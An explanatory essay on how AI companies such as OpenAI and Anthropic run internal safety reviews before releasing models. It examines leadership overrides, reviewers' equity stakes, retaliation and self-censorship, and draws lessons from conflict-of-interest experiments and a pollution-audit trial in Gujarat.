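# Retaliation and conflicts of interest in internal AI release reviews

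## Who reviews an AI release and who decides

A release review is an AI company's own assessment of whether a model is safe enough to release. Employees called reviewers do most of this work. They measure what the model can do, check whether its safeguards work, and advise on the release. A negative recommendation is a reviewer's advice to block, delay or restrict a release, and an override is a leader's decision to release the model anyway. Large developers usually set the rules in a safety framework, a published document that sets out which capabilities require which safeguards and who decides on releases.

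Reviewers depend on the company's leaders for their pay, shares, promotions and jobs, and those leaders often want the release. Whether this biases their advice depends partly on character and partly on how the review is set up: who hears the advice first, who can ignore it, and who picks the reviewers. Outsiders see little of this. Kumari reports in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that much of the testing still takes place inside the companies that build the models.

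OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has published enough about its procedure for a reader to follow a model through it.

### From test results to a recommendation

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, last updated on 15 April 2025, tracks three areas of danger: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. Each area has two thresholds. A model reaches "High" if it makes an existing route to severe harm significantly worse, and "Critical" if it opens a route with no precedent. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

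Suppose OpenAI has a new model that looks good at hacking. Someone first has to decide whether the company's framework applies to it. The framework covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release to the public, and any AI agent that greatly extends what such systems can do, even if only staff will use it. It covers updates to older models only in some cases, for instance when capabilities have jumped unexpectedly. Doubtful cases go to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company, which decides them and is involved in most of the procedure.

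OpenAI (2025) described a Preparedness team whose job was to identify, forecast and quantify dangerous capabilities. *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (ETV Bharat, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had dissolved the team and moved its senior people into other teams. An OpenAI spokesperson denied this and told ETV Bharat that the leaders for the three risk areas all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. On either account, the people who measure dangerous capabilities report through the company's ordinary management.

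The testers run automated evaluations with warning levels set in advance. They test a version of the model that almost never refuses a request, at its strongest settings, because a determined attacker would try to get that much out of it. They then send the advisory group a Capabilities Report with the results and any remarks that affect how to read them. The group can find that the model has or hasn't crossed a threshold, or ask for a "deep dive", such as expert attempts to break the model or a study by outside evaluators.

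OpenAI asks for a "holistic judgment" on all the evidence, including how sound the tests were, rather than on the scores alone. That is sensible, because nobody should release or block a model based on a bad test. But it means that two honest reviewers can read the same scores differently, and that a reviewer can lean towards the answer the boss wants without writing anything false.

If the group finds that the imaginary model has reached High, staff write a Safeguards Report. In it, they list the ways the model could lead to severe harm, match safeguards to each, give the evidence that those safeguards work, and estimate the remaining risk. After reading the report, the group can recommend deployment, ask for more evidence on the safeguards, or find the safeguards insufficient and recommend stronger ones or different conditions for the release.

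That last option is the negative recommendation, and it is worth noticing how mild it is. None of the three is a plain "don't release this". OpenAI adds that the group will try to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still mitigating the risk. (The rule for Critical models is harsher: OpenAI is to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.)

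The group also considers the risk that other companies' models already pose. If a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements, provided that this doesn't meaningfully raise the overall risk, that it admits the change publicly, and that its safeguards stay stricter than the rival's. A manager can therefore properly ask a reviewer about a competitor's launch, and the reviewer has to work out whether the question is about risk or about the market.

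### From the recommendation to the decision

The advisory group sends every recommendation to what OpenAI calls Leadership, meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. Leadership can accept the advice in full or in part, or reject it. It makes the final decision on whether to release and accepts any remaining risk. OpenAI states "for the avoidance of doubt" that Leadership can also decide without the group's participation. It adds that the group has no power to "filibuster", so delays or continued objections from the group can't by themselves hold up a launch.

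A finding can also change before it reaches the chief executive. The person who compiles a report chooses how to summarise a tester's result. The advisory group's chair makes any final decision the group needs, and the framework contains no procedure for sending a dissenting member's view upwards alongside the majority's. A tester who wrote "these safeguards fail" might learn only later that the recommendation read "monitor closely after launch". As a partial remedy, OpenAI documents the reports the group receives and the group's reasoning, and employees may ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive material.

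Leadership also appoints the members of the group that advises it, including the chair. Members serve for one year, after which Leadership may reappoint them. OpenAI says this is meant to mix continuity with fresh perspectives, which is a reasonable aim. Still, a member who wants a second year needs the goodwill of the person whose launch the group may have to oppose. The framework has no rule on removing a member mid-term.

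The board of directors oversees Leadership. Its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the Board may reverse a decision or order a different course. This is in principle the strongest check in the procedure, because the Board doesn't answer to the chief executive, but its strength depends on when the Board acts and what it knows. The framework doesn't require the Board to approve a release beforehand, and a reversal after launch can't undo what users have already done with the model. A reviewer whom Leadership has overruled also isn't guaranteed a hearing before the committee.

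The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) recommends that OpenAI remove Leadership's ability to override the advisory group. The case for keeping the override is that a chief executive is one identifiable person whom others can hold responsible, and that a group of experts on catastrophic risk can also be wrong. If OpenAI does remove it, the appointment process would need to change too, because a Leadership that still chose the group's members every year could pick people who were unlikely to use their new veto.

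Leadership can reject the group's advice, but how often it does so is much harder to establish. *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*, an Israel National News article relaying CNBC, reports that in September 2026, the day before its developer conference, OpenAI dropped the planned release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because it had failed the company's safety requirements. So OpenAI will sometimes give up a launch on safety grounds, even at an awkward moment. But the article doesn't identify who recommended or made the decision. Reviewers may have objected and Leadership listened, or Leadership may have reached the same view unprompted. Either way, both would have agreed to cancel, so the case is weak evidence of what happens when they disagree.

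### What changed in 2026

OpenAI published a second rulebook, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, on 28 May 2026 to meet new legal requirements, mainly California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. In the announcement, OpenAI (2026) called the older framework "the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks, so both remain in effect.

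The newer document covers smaller disasters, including incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. It also seems to set a firmer limit on deployment. If the remaining risk is above acceptable levels, OpenAI doesn't deploy the model until further safeguards bring the risk down. OpenAI doesn't say who judges what is acceptable, but refers the reader to the decision rules in the older framework, which leave the decision to Leadership.

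| | OpenAI, April 2025 | OpenAI, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who recommends | Safety Advisory Group, for every covered release | Safety Advisory Group and outside experts, "as available and appropriate" |
| Who decides | Chief executive or a designated person | No separate rule; refers to April 2025 |
| Who can stop the decision | The Board, which may reverse it | As in April 2025; the board of OpenAI Ireland also oversees risk for EU purposes |
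| Who appoints and removes the reviewers | Leadership appoints the group and its chair; no rule on removal | No separate rule; refers to April 2025 |

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, divides a model's life into research, use by OpenAI's own employees, and public release, and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. Reviewers therefore get a say well before a launch date is near, when rejecting a model would disrupt the company less. The paper is less clear about who receives the reviewers' findings. OpenAI writes that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the Board's committee.

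That "may" could mean that the advisory group's involvement is optional, or that the group sees only some determinations. Under the April 2025 framework, the group reviews every covered deployment. A blog post doesn't repeal that framework, so it is safer to assume the duty still applies to public releases. At earlier stages, a reviewer can't count on the group hearing about a finding.

OpenAI said on 18 August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). By mid-November there was no public sign of the new version. In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, OpenAI designated a model as Critical for the first time, but the post's link to the framework still led to the April 2025 update. OpenAI's *Safety* news page lists no new framework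 among its posts from 7 October to 9 November, and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), dated 17 November, uses the same three risk areas and the same High and Critical levels.

OpenAI could already be using a revised framework internally, or could have revised it without changing the old categories. But in April 2025 the company wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical, and it did not publicly do so. For now, anyone judging an OpenAI release has to hold the company to the April 2025 text.

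The four questions in the table also apply to other developers. At Anthropic, answering them requires knowing how the current Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's safety framework, divides authority among the Responsible Scaling Officer (who oversees the policy), the chief executive and the board. The Future of Life Institute urges Anthropic to reverse what it describes as a "walk-back on pause commitments" in version 3.0 of the policy. A firm commitment would require a pause when a reviewer finds the safeguards inadequate, whereas without one, leaders can weigh that finding against other arguments. At Google DeepMind, Kumari describes automated tests and specialist teams who try to break the model, but testing doesn't settle who may overrule the testers.

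### Conflict of interest, retaliation and self-censorship

A conflict of interest is a personal stake in the outcome that could bias a reviewer's judgment, whether or not it does. A reviewer at OpenAI who owns shares in the company has one. ETV Bharat reported that OpenAI is preparing for a stock-market listing that could value it at up to $1 trillion. A long delay to an important model might lower that valuation. Saying that she has a conflict of interest doesn't accuse her of anything, because she has one even if she is scrupulous and never thinks about the share price.

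Retaliation is penalizing someone for raising a concern. The penalty can be dismissal or the loss of a bonus, duties or access. Suppose a reviewer recommends against a release in March, and in April her manager takes her off the next review, saying she "isn't a team player". If the manager removed her because of the March recommendation, that is retaliation, and the remark about teamwork is a pretext, meaning a stated reason that hides the real one. These disputes are hard to resolve from outside because the removal would look the same if the manager had settled the assignments in January, in which case it wouldn't be retaliation.

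Self-censorship means softening or withholding a concern for fear of the consequences. For example, a reviewer might believe that a model's safeguards are insufficient but, remembering what happened to his colleague in April, write that the evidence is incomplete and that further testing would be useful. Under OpenAI's rules, he has moved from the third option to the second. Nobody has threatened him, and there is no record of pressure. Anyone checking the review would struggle to detect this, because the advisory group has a legitimate duty to avoid needless disruption, and a recommendation softened out of fear can use exactly the same words as one that is properly restrained.

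### How a reviewer differs from other whistleblowers

People usually picture a whistleblower as an employee who comes across wrongdoing and decides to report it, such as an accountant who notices false invoices. Finding them may not be part of her job. She can choose whether to report them, when, and to whom, and sometimes she can do it anonymously.

A reviewer has almost no choice about how she raises a problem. The company pays her to look for reasons not to release the model, she has to report by a deadline, and her colleagues know who wrote the assessment. Her findings go first to the people who need her advice, who are also the people who may punish her for it. If she stays silent about a problem, she has in effect approved the release, whereas an accountant who stays silent leaves matters as they were.

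The reviewer's position also makes a penalty easier to disguise. Managers are entitled to judge the quality of her work, including a negative recommendation, so a leader who dislikes her conclusion can call the analysis weak or badly calibrated. Sometimes the leader will be right, and a rule that protected every negative recommendation from criticism would also protect bad analysis.

Finally, an overruled reviewer may have no wrongdoing to report. Under OpenAI's separate Raising Concerns Policy, any employee can report possible violations of the framework or concerns about how the company implements it. But the framework allows Leadership to reject the advisory group's recommendation, so the reviewer can say that the decision was reckless and still be unable to name a rule that anyone broke. Her recommendation may not even count as a protected disclosure, a report that an employer cannot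 legally punish someone for making. If someone alters her test results or hides them from the advisory group, however, she has misconduct to report as well as a risk to assess, and she is a whistleblower in the ordinary sense.

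## Working out what a reviewer risks by saying no

A reviewer has to write her recommendation before she knows how her leaders will take it, so her advice depends on what she thinks she could lose by opposing the release, and how likely that seems to her. She may lose nothing, since her leaders may agree with her, or disagree and think no worse of her.

### What she could lose

The first risk to consider is that the reviewer could lose her job, because she would usually lose other things with it. The largest of these is often unvested equity. AI companies pay staff partly in shares or options to buy shares, which vest, or become the employee's to keep, in stages while she works there. If the company dismisses her, she normally forfeits whatever hasn't vested.

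Anthropic's stock-market listing on 19 November 2026 gives an idea of the sums at stake. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Is Just Five Years Old*, the company's filing showed 1.03 billion shares in stock awards whose service requirements employees would not yet have met by that date. At the offer price of $83, those shares come to about $85 billion, or some $16 million for each of Anthropic's 5,300 employees. This average is crude, and Anthropic hasn't disclosed how the equity is divided among its staff. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth*, counts at least 400 early hires with $100 million or more, while The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO to mint thousands of millionaires* cites an estimate of 598 from Hill, a marketplace for private-company shares. A reviewer, especially a recent hire, might hold far less than the average.

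Vested equity is harder for an angry manager to take away, although a 2024 dispute over OpenAI's exit agreements was about whether departing staff could lose even that. About half of the paper gains on Anthropic's staff options had vested at the end of June, based on figures in IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*, and about 61% had vested by the end of September, based on figures in The Business Times. A reviewer has less to lose from dismissal with every month she stays, unless the company keeps granting her more equity.

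But vested shares can fall in price if a delay disappoints investors, and she then loses money even if her manager is grateful for the warning. This matters most before a sale or a listing. In April 2026 Anthropic let some shareholders, including staff, sell at about $25.91 a share, and seven months later the offer price was $83. The value of 50,000 shares would have risen from $1.3 million to $4.2 million. A reviewer who thought a delay might postpone such a listing would have an obvious reason to hope the model was safe.

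A reviewer's financial exposure continues after the listing. Anthropic's non-founder employees could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day and can sell another 35% after the annual results. After that, most must use trading plans that fix the number of shares, price and date in advance, and many must wait 60 days before the first sale, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. The schedule in Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* shows that staged releases for insiders continue past the company's results for the second quarter of 2027.

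These rules are a sensible guard against insider trading, but they also prevent a reviewer who finds a serious problem from selling before the news gets out, so she bears any fall in price that her finding causes. Ordinary swings are already large. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) reported that the shares opened at $111.50 and closed the next day at $88.30, a difference of about $1.2 million on 50,000 shares. There is no sign that a release decision contributed to the drop.

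OpenAI's staff are still waiting for the company to list, which may happen in 2027. Mint's *ChatGPT's free tier to stay, but OpenAI to push subscriptions, ads* describes a December 2026 memo in which the company's president, Greg Brockman, told employees that "our most important business metric will be top-line revenue". He wants to maximise "time-discounted revenue", in which money counts for less the later it arrives, so a delay lowers the total even if the model eventually launches. Brockman also told staff to resist commercial pressures that get in the way of the company's mission, and promised to keep prioritising safeguards. A reviewer who reads the memo has to guess whether her manager will give more weight to revenue or to the mission and safeguards when considering her for promotion.

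A reviewer's lost promotion is hard to trace to her recommendation against a release, because the manager only has to prefer somebody else, perhaps months later. Losing access can do more damage to the reviews. A reviewer needs early access to unreleased models and to the meetings where people plan launches. If a leader stops inviting her, she learns about the next launch too late to test the model properly. Her next report is weaker, and the leader can cite its weakness as a reason for having left her out.

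The reviewer's colleagues own shares too, so she may lose them a great deal of money if she holds up a launch. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, argue that the social consequences of reporting may be especially severe in AI because the industry is so tight-knit. That also affects her future references, since a hiring manager at another company may ask a friend what she is like to work with. On the other hand, people with the right skills are in great demand. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has claimed that Meta offered several of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Someone with an offer like that has little to fear from dismissal, but a company that pays so much for people who build models may not pay as much for someone known for blocking releases.

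Finally, a reviewer may be in the country on a visa that her employer sponsors. If she loses her job and can't find another sponsor in time, she and her family may have to leave. Dismissal is therefore a much heavier penalty for her than for a colleague who is a citizen.

### Fear, hope, loyalty and futility

A reviewer might keep quiet because she fears punishment, hopes to profit from the launch, feels loyal to the company and the people in it, or believes that her leaders will release the model whatever she writes. These reasons all lead to the same approval, so they're easy to confuse, but they need different remedies.

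One way to tell apart reviewers' reasons for staying silent is to imagine changing one thing at a time. A frightened reviewer would speak up if the company could guarantee her job, her unvested shares and her standing. A reviewer who wants the share price to rise would not, because she would still gain from a launch, but paying her in cash instead of shares might change her mind. A reviewer who thinks objecting is useless would need to see leaders accept some negative recommendations. A loyal reviewer might stay silent despite all these changes, because she sincerely believes that a delay would let a less careful rival take the lead.

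Hoping for a gain doesn't have to be selfish, either. Fore reports that Anthropic's seven cofounders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity. An employee with a similar plan could tell herself that a lower share price means less money for charity, and find that motive easier to accept than wanting a bigger house.

Beri and Baker tried to separate some of these motives in 30 whistleblower cases from 1978 to 2020, drawn at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers. They found fear of retaliation in at least 43% of the cases, fear of losing social standing in at least 47%, and doubt that anyone would act on the report in at least 40%. The true figures could be much higher (up to 83% for both retaliation and doubt), because evidence on motives was often missing. So doubt that anyone would act may be about as common as fear of retaliation, and a company's promise not to punish people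 would not address that doubt on its own.

They found that the person had worried about the effect on the organisation in only two of the 30 cases. This is weak evidence that loyalty hardly matters, because everyone in the sample eventually reported. Employees who stayed silent out of loyalty would not have been on the lists.

The same caution applies to what happened to these people afterwards. Between 57% and 67% faced retaliation and 43–57% saw their careers suffer, though 17–30% ended up better off. We can't apply these figures directly to a reviewer, because the cases are famous and at least 83% of the whistleblowers eventually took their concerns outside the organisation, whereas a reviewer who recommends against a release is doing what the company hired her to do. Her risk of retaliation is probably lower, but we can't tell from these cases how much lower.

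Some recent evidence bears on whether objecting is futile at AI companies. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates. Employees said they feared executives would choose profits over safety, and several said executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that new safety requirements could slow the company's releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said the company might hold back "even when it costs us", and cited a recent model whose training it had delayed to improve security.

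The employees are unnamed, and IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* points out that the article includes no executive's response to the specific charge about profits. It also isn't clear how many of the employees review releases, or whether any has withheld a concern. They may be wrong about their leaders, since OpenAI canceled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra on safety grounds. But a reviewer who believes the executives are out of touch will expect them to overrule her, even if she is wrong about them.

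### An illustration with invented numbers

A simple model of the reviewer's incentives shows how fear of retaliation combines with doubt that an objection would change anything. All its numbers are invented, so it can't predict what a real reviewer would do.

Suppose a reviewer thinks that an AI model has a chance p of causing serious harm if the company releases it. A negative recommendation adds a chance r that she loses equity worth E. If she approves the model and the harm occurs, there is a chance q that she pays a personal cost C, such as a lawsuit or a ruined reputation. She values preventing the harm at W, meaning the amount of her own money that she would give up to be sure of preventing it. If she objects, there is a chance o that her leaders override her and release the model anyway. She then objects when

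p × [qC + (1 − o)W] > rE

The right-hand side is the reviewer's expected loss from objecting, and the left-hand side is her expected gain. She escapes the blame whether or not her leaders listen, but she prevents the harm only if they do.

Suppose a reviewer has a 10% chance of suffering retaliation if she objects to a release, and retaliation would cost her $2 million. Objecting then costs her $200,000 on average. If she approves the release and it causes harm, she has a 20% chance of being blamed, which would cost her $1 million. Escaping that blame is worth $200,000 to her if the harm is certain. She also values preventing the harm at $2 million, but her leaders override nine objections in ten, so the chance of preventing it is worth another $200,000. The two benefits total $400,000 if the harm is certain and shrink in proportion as it becomes less likely, so they exceed the $200,000 cost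 of objecting only if the probability of harm is above 50%.

| Chance of losing the equity (r) | Chance of an override (o) | She objects if the risk of harm is above |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 50% |
| 10% | 20% | 11% |
| 1% | 90% | 5% |
| 1% | 20% | about 1% |

In the first row, the reviewer would approve a model she thought had a 40% chance of causing serious harm. She may care a good deal about the victims, but she expects that an objection probably wouldn't change what happens to them and might cost her $2 million. If she were certain she would be overridden, she wouldn't object at any level of risk.

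Fewer overrides and better protection from penalties both help, and they help most together. With these numbers, better protection alone helps more than fewer overrides alone, but that depends on the values chosen and how much each factor changes.

The $2 million figure for E may also be too low. If E is $16 million, roughly the average for Anthropic's unvested stock awards, she objects only once the risk reaches 89%, even if just 20% of objections are overridden. Cutting r to 1% still leaves the threshold at 9%. This probably overstates the effect of great wealth, because someone who already has $30 million in the bank may mind losing the next $16 million much less. A rich reviewer can therefore be more independent than one with a mortgage and a single year of vested shares.

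The formula also omits the share price. Suppose she has another $10 million in vested shares, and that blocking the release would knock 2% off their value. That is a loss of $200,000, but she suffers it only if her leaders listen. With overrides at 20%, her threshold rises from 11% to 20%. Cutting the chance of a penalty to 1% now gets it down to only 10%, where before it fell to about 1%, because no protection against retaliation can protect her from the market. (A disaster after the release would hurt the share price too, which gives shareholders some reason for caution, provided they expect still to own the shares when it happens.)

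Another simplification is treating p as fixed. A reviewer rarely has a precise estimate of the risk, and experiments on biased judgment suggest that a stake in the answer can shift the estimate itself. She might then approve the model because she has sincerely come to believe it's safe. In practice, r and o aren't independent either. A leader who plans to override her may not bother to punish her, while one who has to cancel a launch because of her may be furious enough to do so.

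Some people would write down what they found whether their shares were worth $2 million or $200 million, and no amount would change that. Beri and Baker found a moral motive in at least 26 of their 30 cases. Whistleblowers are an unusual group, but many people who choose to work on AI safety presumably care about more than their shares. It would be a mistake to design a review on the assumption that money would sway every reviewer, or to rely on finding enough reviewers it wouldn't sway.

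Other reviewers gain from appearing cautious. Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the US Food and Drug Administration, rejected the application to sell thalidomide, which turned out to cause birth defects, and people still remember her for it. She was right, and she worked for the regulator rather than the manufacturer. But a reviewer at an AI company could also build a reputation on blocking models, and she would rarely get the blame if one of them turned out to be harmless. If she lost nothing by objecting, she would object at any risk above zero. For a catastrophe with thousands of deaths, a threshold near 1% may be about right or even too high. For a lesser harm, that threshold could keep a useful product from many people for little benefit.

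### How advice bends without a false report

In practice, the reviewer has many options between objecting and approving that the formula leaves out, and she can take most of them without writing anything untrue.

A reviewer can avoid saying no by answering a narrower question. Asked whether a model helps people make biological weapons, she might test only whether it helps complete beginners, and find that it doesn't. Her report would be accurate, even though the model might give a trained biologist a lot of help. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for regulating AI models, recounts an example of narrow testing from 1937. The control laboratory of S.E. Massengill, an American drug company, cleared a liquid medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide after testing its flavour, appearance and fragrance. The medicine contained a poison used as antifreeze, but nobody tested whether it was toxic until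 patients began to die. It killed more than 100 people. There is no evidence that anyone pressed the laboratory to leave toxicity out, but the case shows how little a clearance can mean when the tests don't address the danger.

She can also demand better evidence of danger than of safety. Suppose a test detects a dangerous capability 80% of the time when it is present. If she accepts a reassuring result at once but repeats the test after every alarming one, and reports a danger only if both runs find it, she will catch it 64% of the time (assuming the errors in the two runs are unrelated). Nobody would criticise her for repeating a surprising test, because that is good scientific practice, but she is wrong to repeat only the tests with unwelcome results.

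A reviewer can also soften a finding through her choice of words. She can change "The safeguards failed in 30 of 100 attacks" to "the safeguards showed some limitations under adversarial conditions". The second version is true, but a busy executive could read it without alarm.

A reviewer who would have liked to block a release may propose conditions instead. This is often the right advice, since a limited launch with close monitoring may deal with the risk. But if she asks the company to strengthen a filter within 30 days of the launch, she has approved using the weak filter until then. The weak filter may stay in place permanently if nobody has to check that the work is finished.

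A reviewer can also say nothing, particularly about problems no one asked her to look for. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams et al., 2025) lists employee self-censorship among the practical obstacles to checking whether an AI company follows its own rules. It also cites earlier auditing research suggesting that employees sometimes tell outside reviewers about problems they had kept from upper management. This may not happen at an AI company, but if it did, an executive could truthfully say she had heard no objections while several of her staff had them.

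Small changes add up when a finding passes through a hierarchy. Suppose a reviewer puts the risk of serious harm at 10%, and each of four managers lowers the figure by a fifth before passing it on. The first reports 8%, the second 6.4%, the third 5.1% and the last 4.1%. A chief executive who blocks any release with a risk above 5% would let this one go ahead.

None of the four managers changed the estimate much. The last one took off a single percentage point, and could say in good faith that the original estimate had looked a little high. The chief executive can't easily correct for this, because she doesn't know how many of the managers softened the number. If she multiplied every estimate by two and a half to be safe, she would badly overstate the risk whenever the managers had passed on the reviewer's figure unchanged. Verbal estimates are even harder to correct, because nobody reading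 "possible" can tell that it used to be "likely".

The group of reviewers can also change. Someone who has been overruled twice may leave, and her replacement may be more comfortable with the company's decisions. Suppose a company has ten reviewers, four of whom would object to a certain model, and picks three at random to assess each release. The chance that at least one of the three would object is 83%. If two of the four leave and the company replaces them with people who wouldn't object, the chance falls to 53%, even though nobody has changed their mind or pressured anyone. Outsiders might even take the more frequent unanimous approvals as evidence that the models were getting safer.

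Valuable equity gives employees a reason to stay. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Makes 5,100 Staff Millionaires on Paper* reports that Andrew Benson, Hill's chief executive, said very few employees leave Anthropic and that they understand what they could give up by leaving. Employees who are likely to object to a release may therefore stay longer than they would at a company with less valuable shares. But the shares also give them more to lose by objecting, and once they have sold enough to speak freely, they can also afford to leave.

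## What experiments and other industries show about dependent reviewers

A reviewer who hides a risk to protect her job at least knows about the risk. The problem would be harder to fix if working for the company changed what she believed, because she would write a reassuring report in good faith. *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) reports three experiments on whether people who have taken one side can become impartial again when they have a financial incentive to.

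### Paying people to be accurate

In one experiment, the experimenters put 112 people into groups of four. One person in each group played the buyer of a company, another played the seller, and the other two acted as their agents. All four read the same documents. Each agent first gave advice that both sides could see, then wrote a private estimate of the company's value that only the experimenters would read. The agents were told to be as impartial as they could. Eight professors of accounting and finance had valued the company at $14 million, and an agent whose private estimate came within $3 million of that earned an extra $3.

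On average, the sellers' agents privately valued the company at $17.6 million and the buyers' agents at $9.8 million, although both groups had the same information and the same reward for accuracy.

The agents had some idea that they were biased, rating their own bias at 4.6 on a scale from 0 to 10. But when asked for a dollar figure, the sellers' agents thought their role had raised their estimates by only $0.9 million, and the buyers' agents thought theirs had lowered them by $0.1 million. Agents also overestimated their accuracy. In a later round with new participants, 57% bet that their estimates were within $1.5 million of the professors', but only 25% were.

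The agents' private estimates didn't differ significantly with how they were paid. Some got a flat $9, some got more if their side struck a better deal, and some hoped their client would reward them with up to $10 of future business. The agents on a flat fee favoured their client even though they had nothing to gain from it, which suggests that the bias came from working for someone rather than from the pay.

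A reviewer's shares could still matter, because the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. It had only 56 agents, spread over two roles and three pay schemes, or about nine per combination. The stakes were also only a few dollars, so the experiment can't show what $2 million in unvested equity does to a person's judgment.

Another experiment, again with 112 people, varied how well the agents knew their clients. All the agents got a flat fee, and the gap between the two sides was still about $5 million. Agents who never met their client favoured the client by $1.4 million on average, compared with $3.5 million for the rest, but that difference could be due to chance.

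Moore and colleagues also tested professionals, giving 139 auditors at a large accounting firm five accounting problems without a clear answer. They told half the auditors that the company they were judging had hired them, and the other half that they worked for an outside investor. The first group approved the company's accounting 29% of the time and the second group 21%. The gap was smaller, but these auditors had unusual reasons to be careful. They had all recently come from Arthur Andersen, which had shut down after a conviction for obstructing justice, and the consent form they signed had "Auditor independence and bias" in its title.

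Moore and colleagues acknowledge that their participants, unlike real auditors, did not risk punishment for fraud. They also acknowledge that the agents might have stuck to their public position in private just to seem consistent. But a reviewer who has told a meeting that the safeguards look good may also want to seem consistent.

If these results apply to AI companies, paying reviewers in cash instead of shares would remove the bias that comes from owning shares but not the bias that comes from taking sides. A promise not to retaliate wouldn't reduce the second bias, because it doesn't come from fear. Keeping reviewers from taking sides might help more. Someone who has spent months helping a product team prepare a launch is a poor choice to judge whether it is safe, even if she is honest and tries hard. Moore and colleagues suggest that ending such allegiances may be the only complete cure,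 but an employee can't entirely end her allegiance to her employer.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Another approach is to accept that reviewers have a stake and change what they gain by being lenient. *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year trial of this approach in Gujarat, an Indian state with a lot of heavy industry.

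Gujarat requires certain factories to have their pollution audited every year, and each factory chooses and pays its own auditor. Auditors who filed false reports could lose their licences, and no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. But factories were paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while researchers estimated that an honest audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees. Some auditors were apparently skipping measurements.

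The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator and studied 473 factories. They left 240 under the old system and changed four things for the other 233:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
- They paid the auditors a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central pool.
- Engineers from independent colleges went back to a random 20% of the sites, unannounced and usually within a couple of weeks, and repeated the measurements. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
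- In the second year, the researchers paid auditors more if their readings were close to the back-checks. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

They also ran back-checks at some factories under the old system, to see how honest the ordinary audits were. The auditors had reported that 93% of these factories were within the legal limit for particulates, an air pollutant, but 59% exceeded it in the back-checks. The auditors' readings bunched just below the limit, where a factory would pass without looking suspiciously clean. Across all pollutants, the auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant.

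The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Some firms worked under both systems at once, and Duflo and colleagues found that the same firm reported more violations at the factories under the new rules, so better auditors joining the scheme can't explain the drop. Auditors' honesty evidently depended a good deal on who chose and paid them.

The factories under the new system also polluted less, though this result is less clear-cut. Average pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations, a measure of how widely readings typically vary. Water pollution accounted for most of the drop, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero. Part of the gap came from a few extremely dirty factories under the old system. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the effect shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, although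 they had reasons to think those readings were real.

The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. Most of the reduction in pollution came from the dirtiest factories, which also had the most to fear from the regulator. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the power over 70% of the time when its inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, but less than 10% of the time when readings were less than 1.5 times the limit. So honest reports seem to have changed the factories' behaviour only where someone was likely to act on them.

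*Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), the same team's report to its funder, also describes a test of doubling government inspections from two to four a year. Inspectors cited more factories for violations, but in a preliminary analysis pollution didn't fall significantly. The researchers attributed this to the several steps that still separated an inspection from a penalty.

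### Which parts could work inside one company

An AI company could adopt a version of each change, but all of them would be weaker because its reviewers are part of the company, whereas the auditors in Gujarat did not work for the factories.

| Change in Gujarat | Possible version at an AI company | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | Someone outside the product team draws reviewers from a pool | A company may have only two or three people who can judge, say, a biological risk |
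| Fixed pay from a central pool | The board sets reviewers' pay from a separate budget | The money still comes from the company, and reviewers may own its shares |
| Back-checks | An outside laboratory repeats a random sample of tests | It can check a measurement, but not so easily a judgment that the remaining risk is acceptable |
| Bonus for accuracy | Reviewers earn more when independent tests confirm their results | Reviewers might aim to match the second tester, and the true risk may stay unknown for years |

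Back-checks look the easiest to copy. Suppose a reviewer softens three test results, and an outside laboratory repeats a random fifth of all the tests. The chance that it repeats at least one of the three is 49%. She might not take that risk, especially if a manager can't tell her in advance which tests are safe to soften. She could also tell anyone who pressured her that the laboratory might catch them both.

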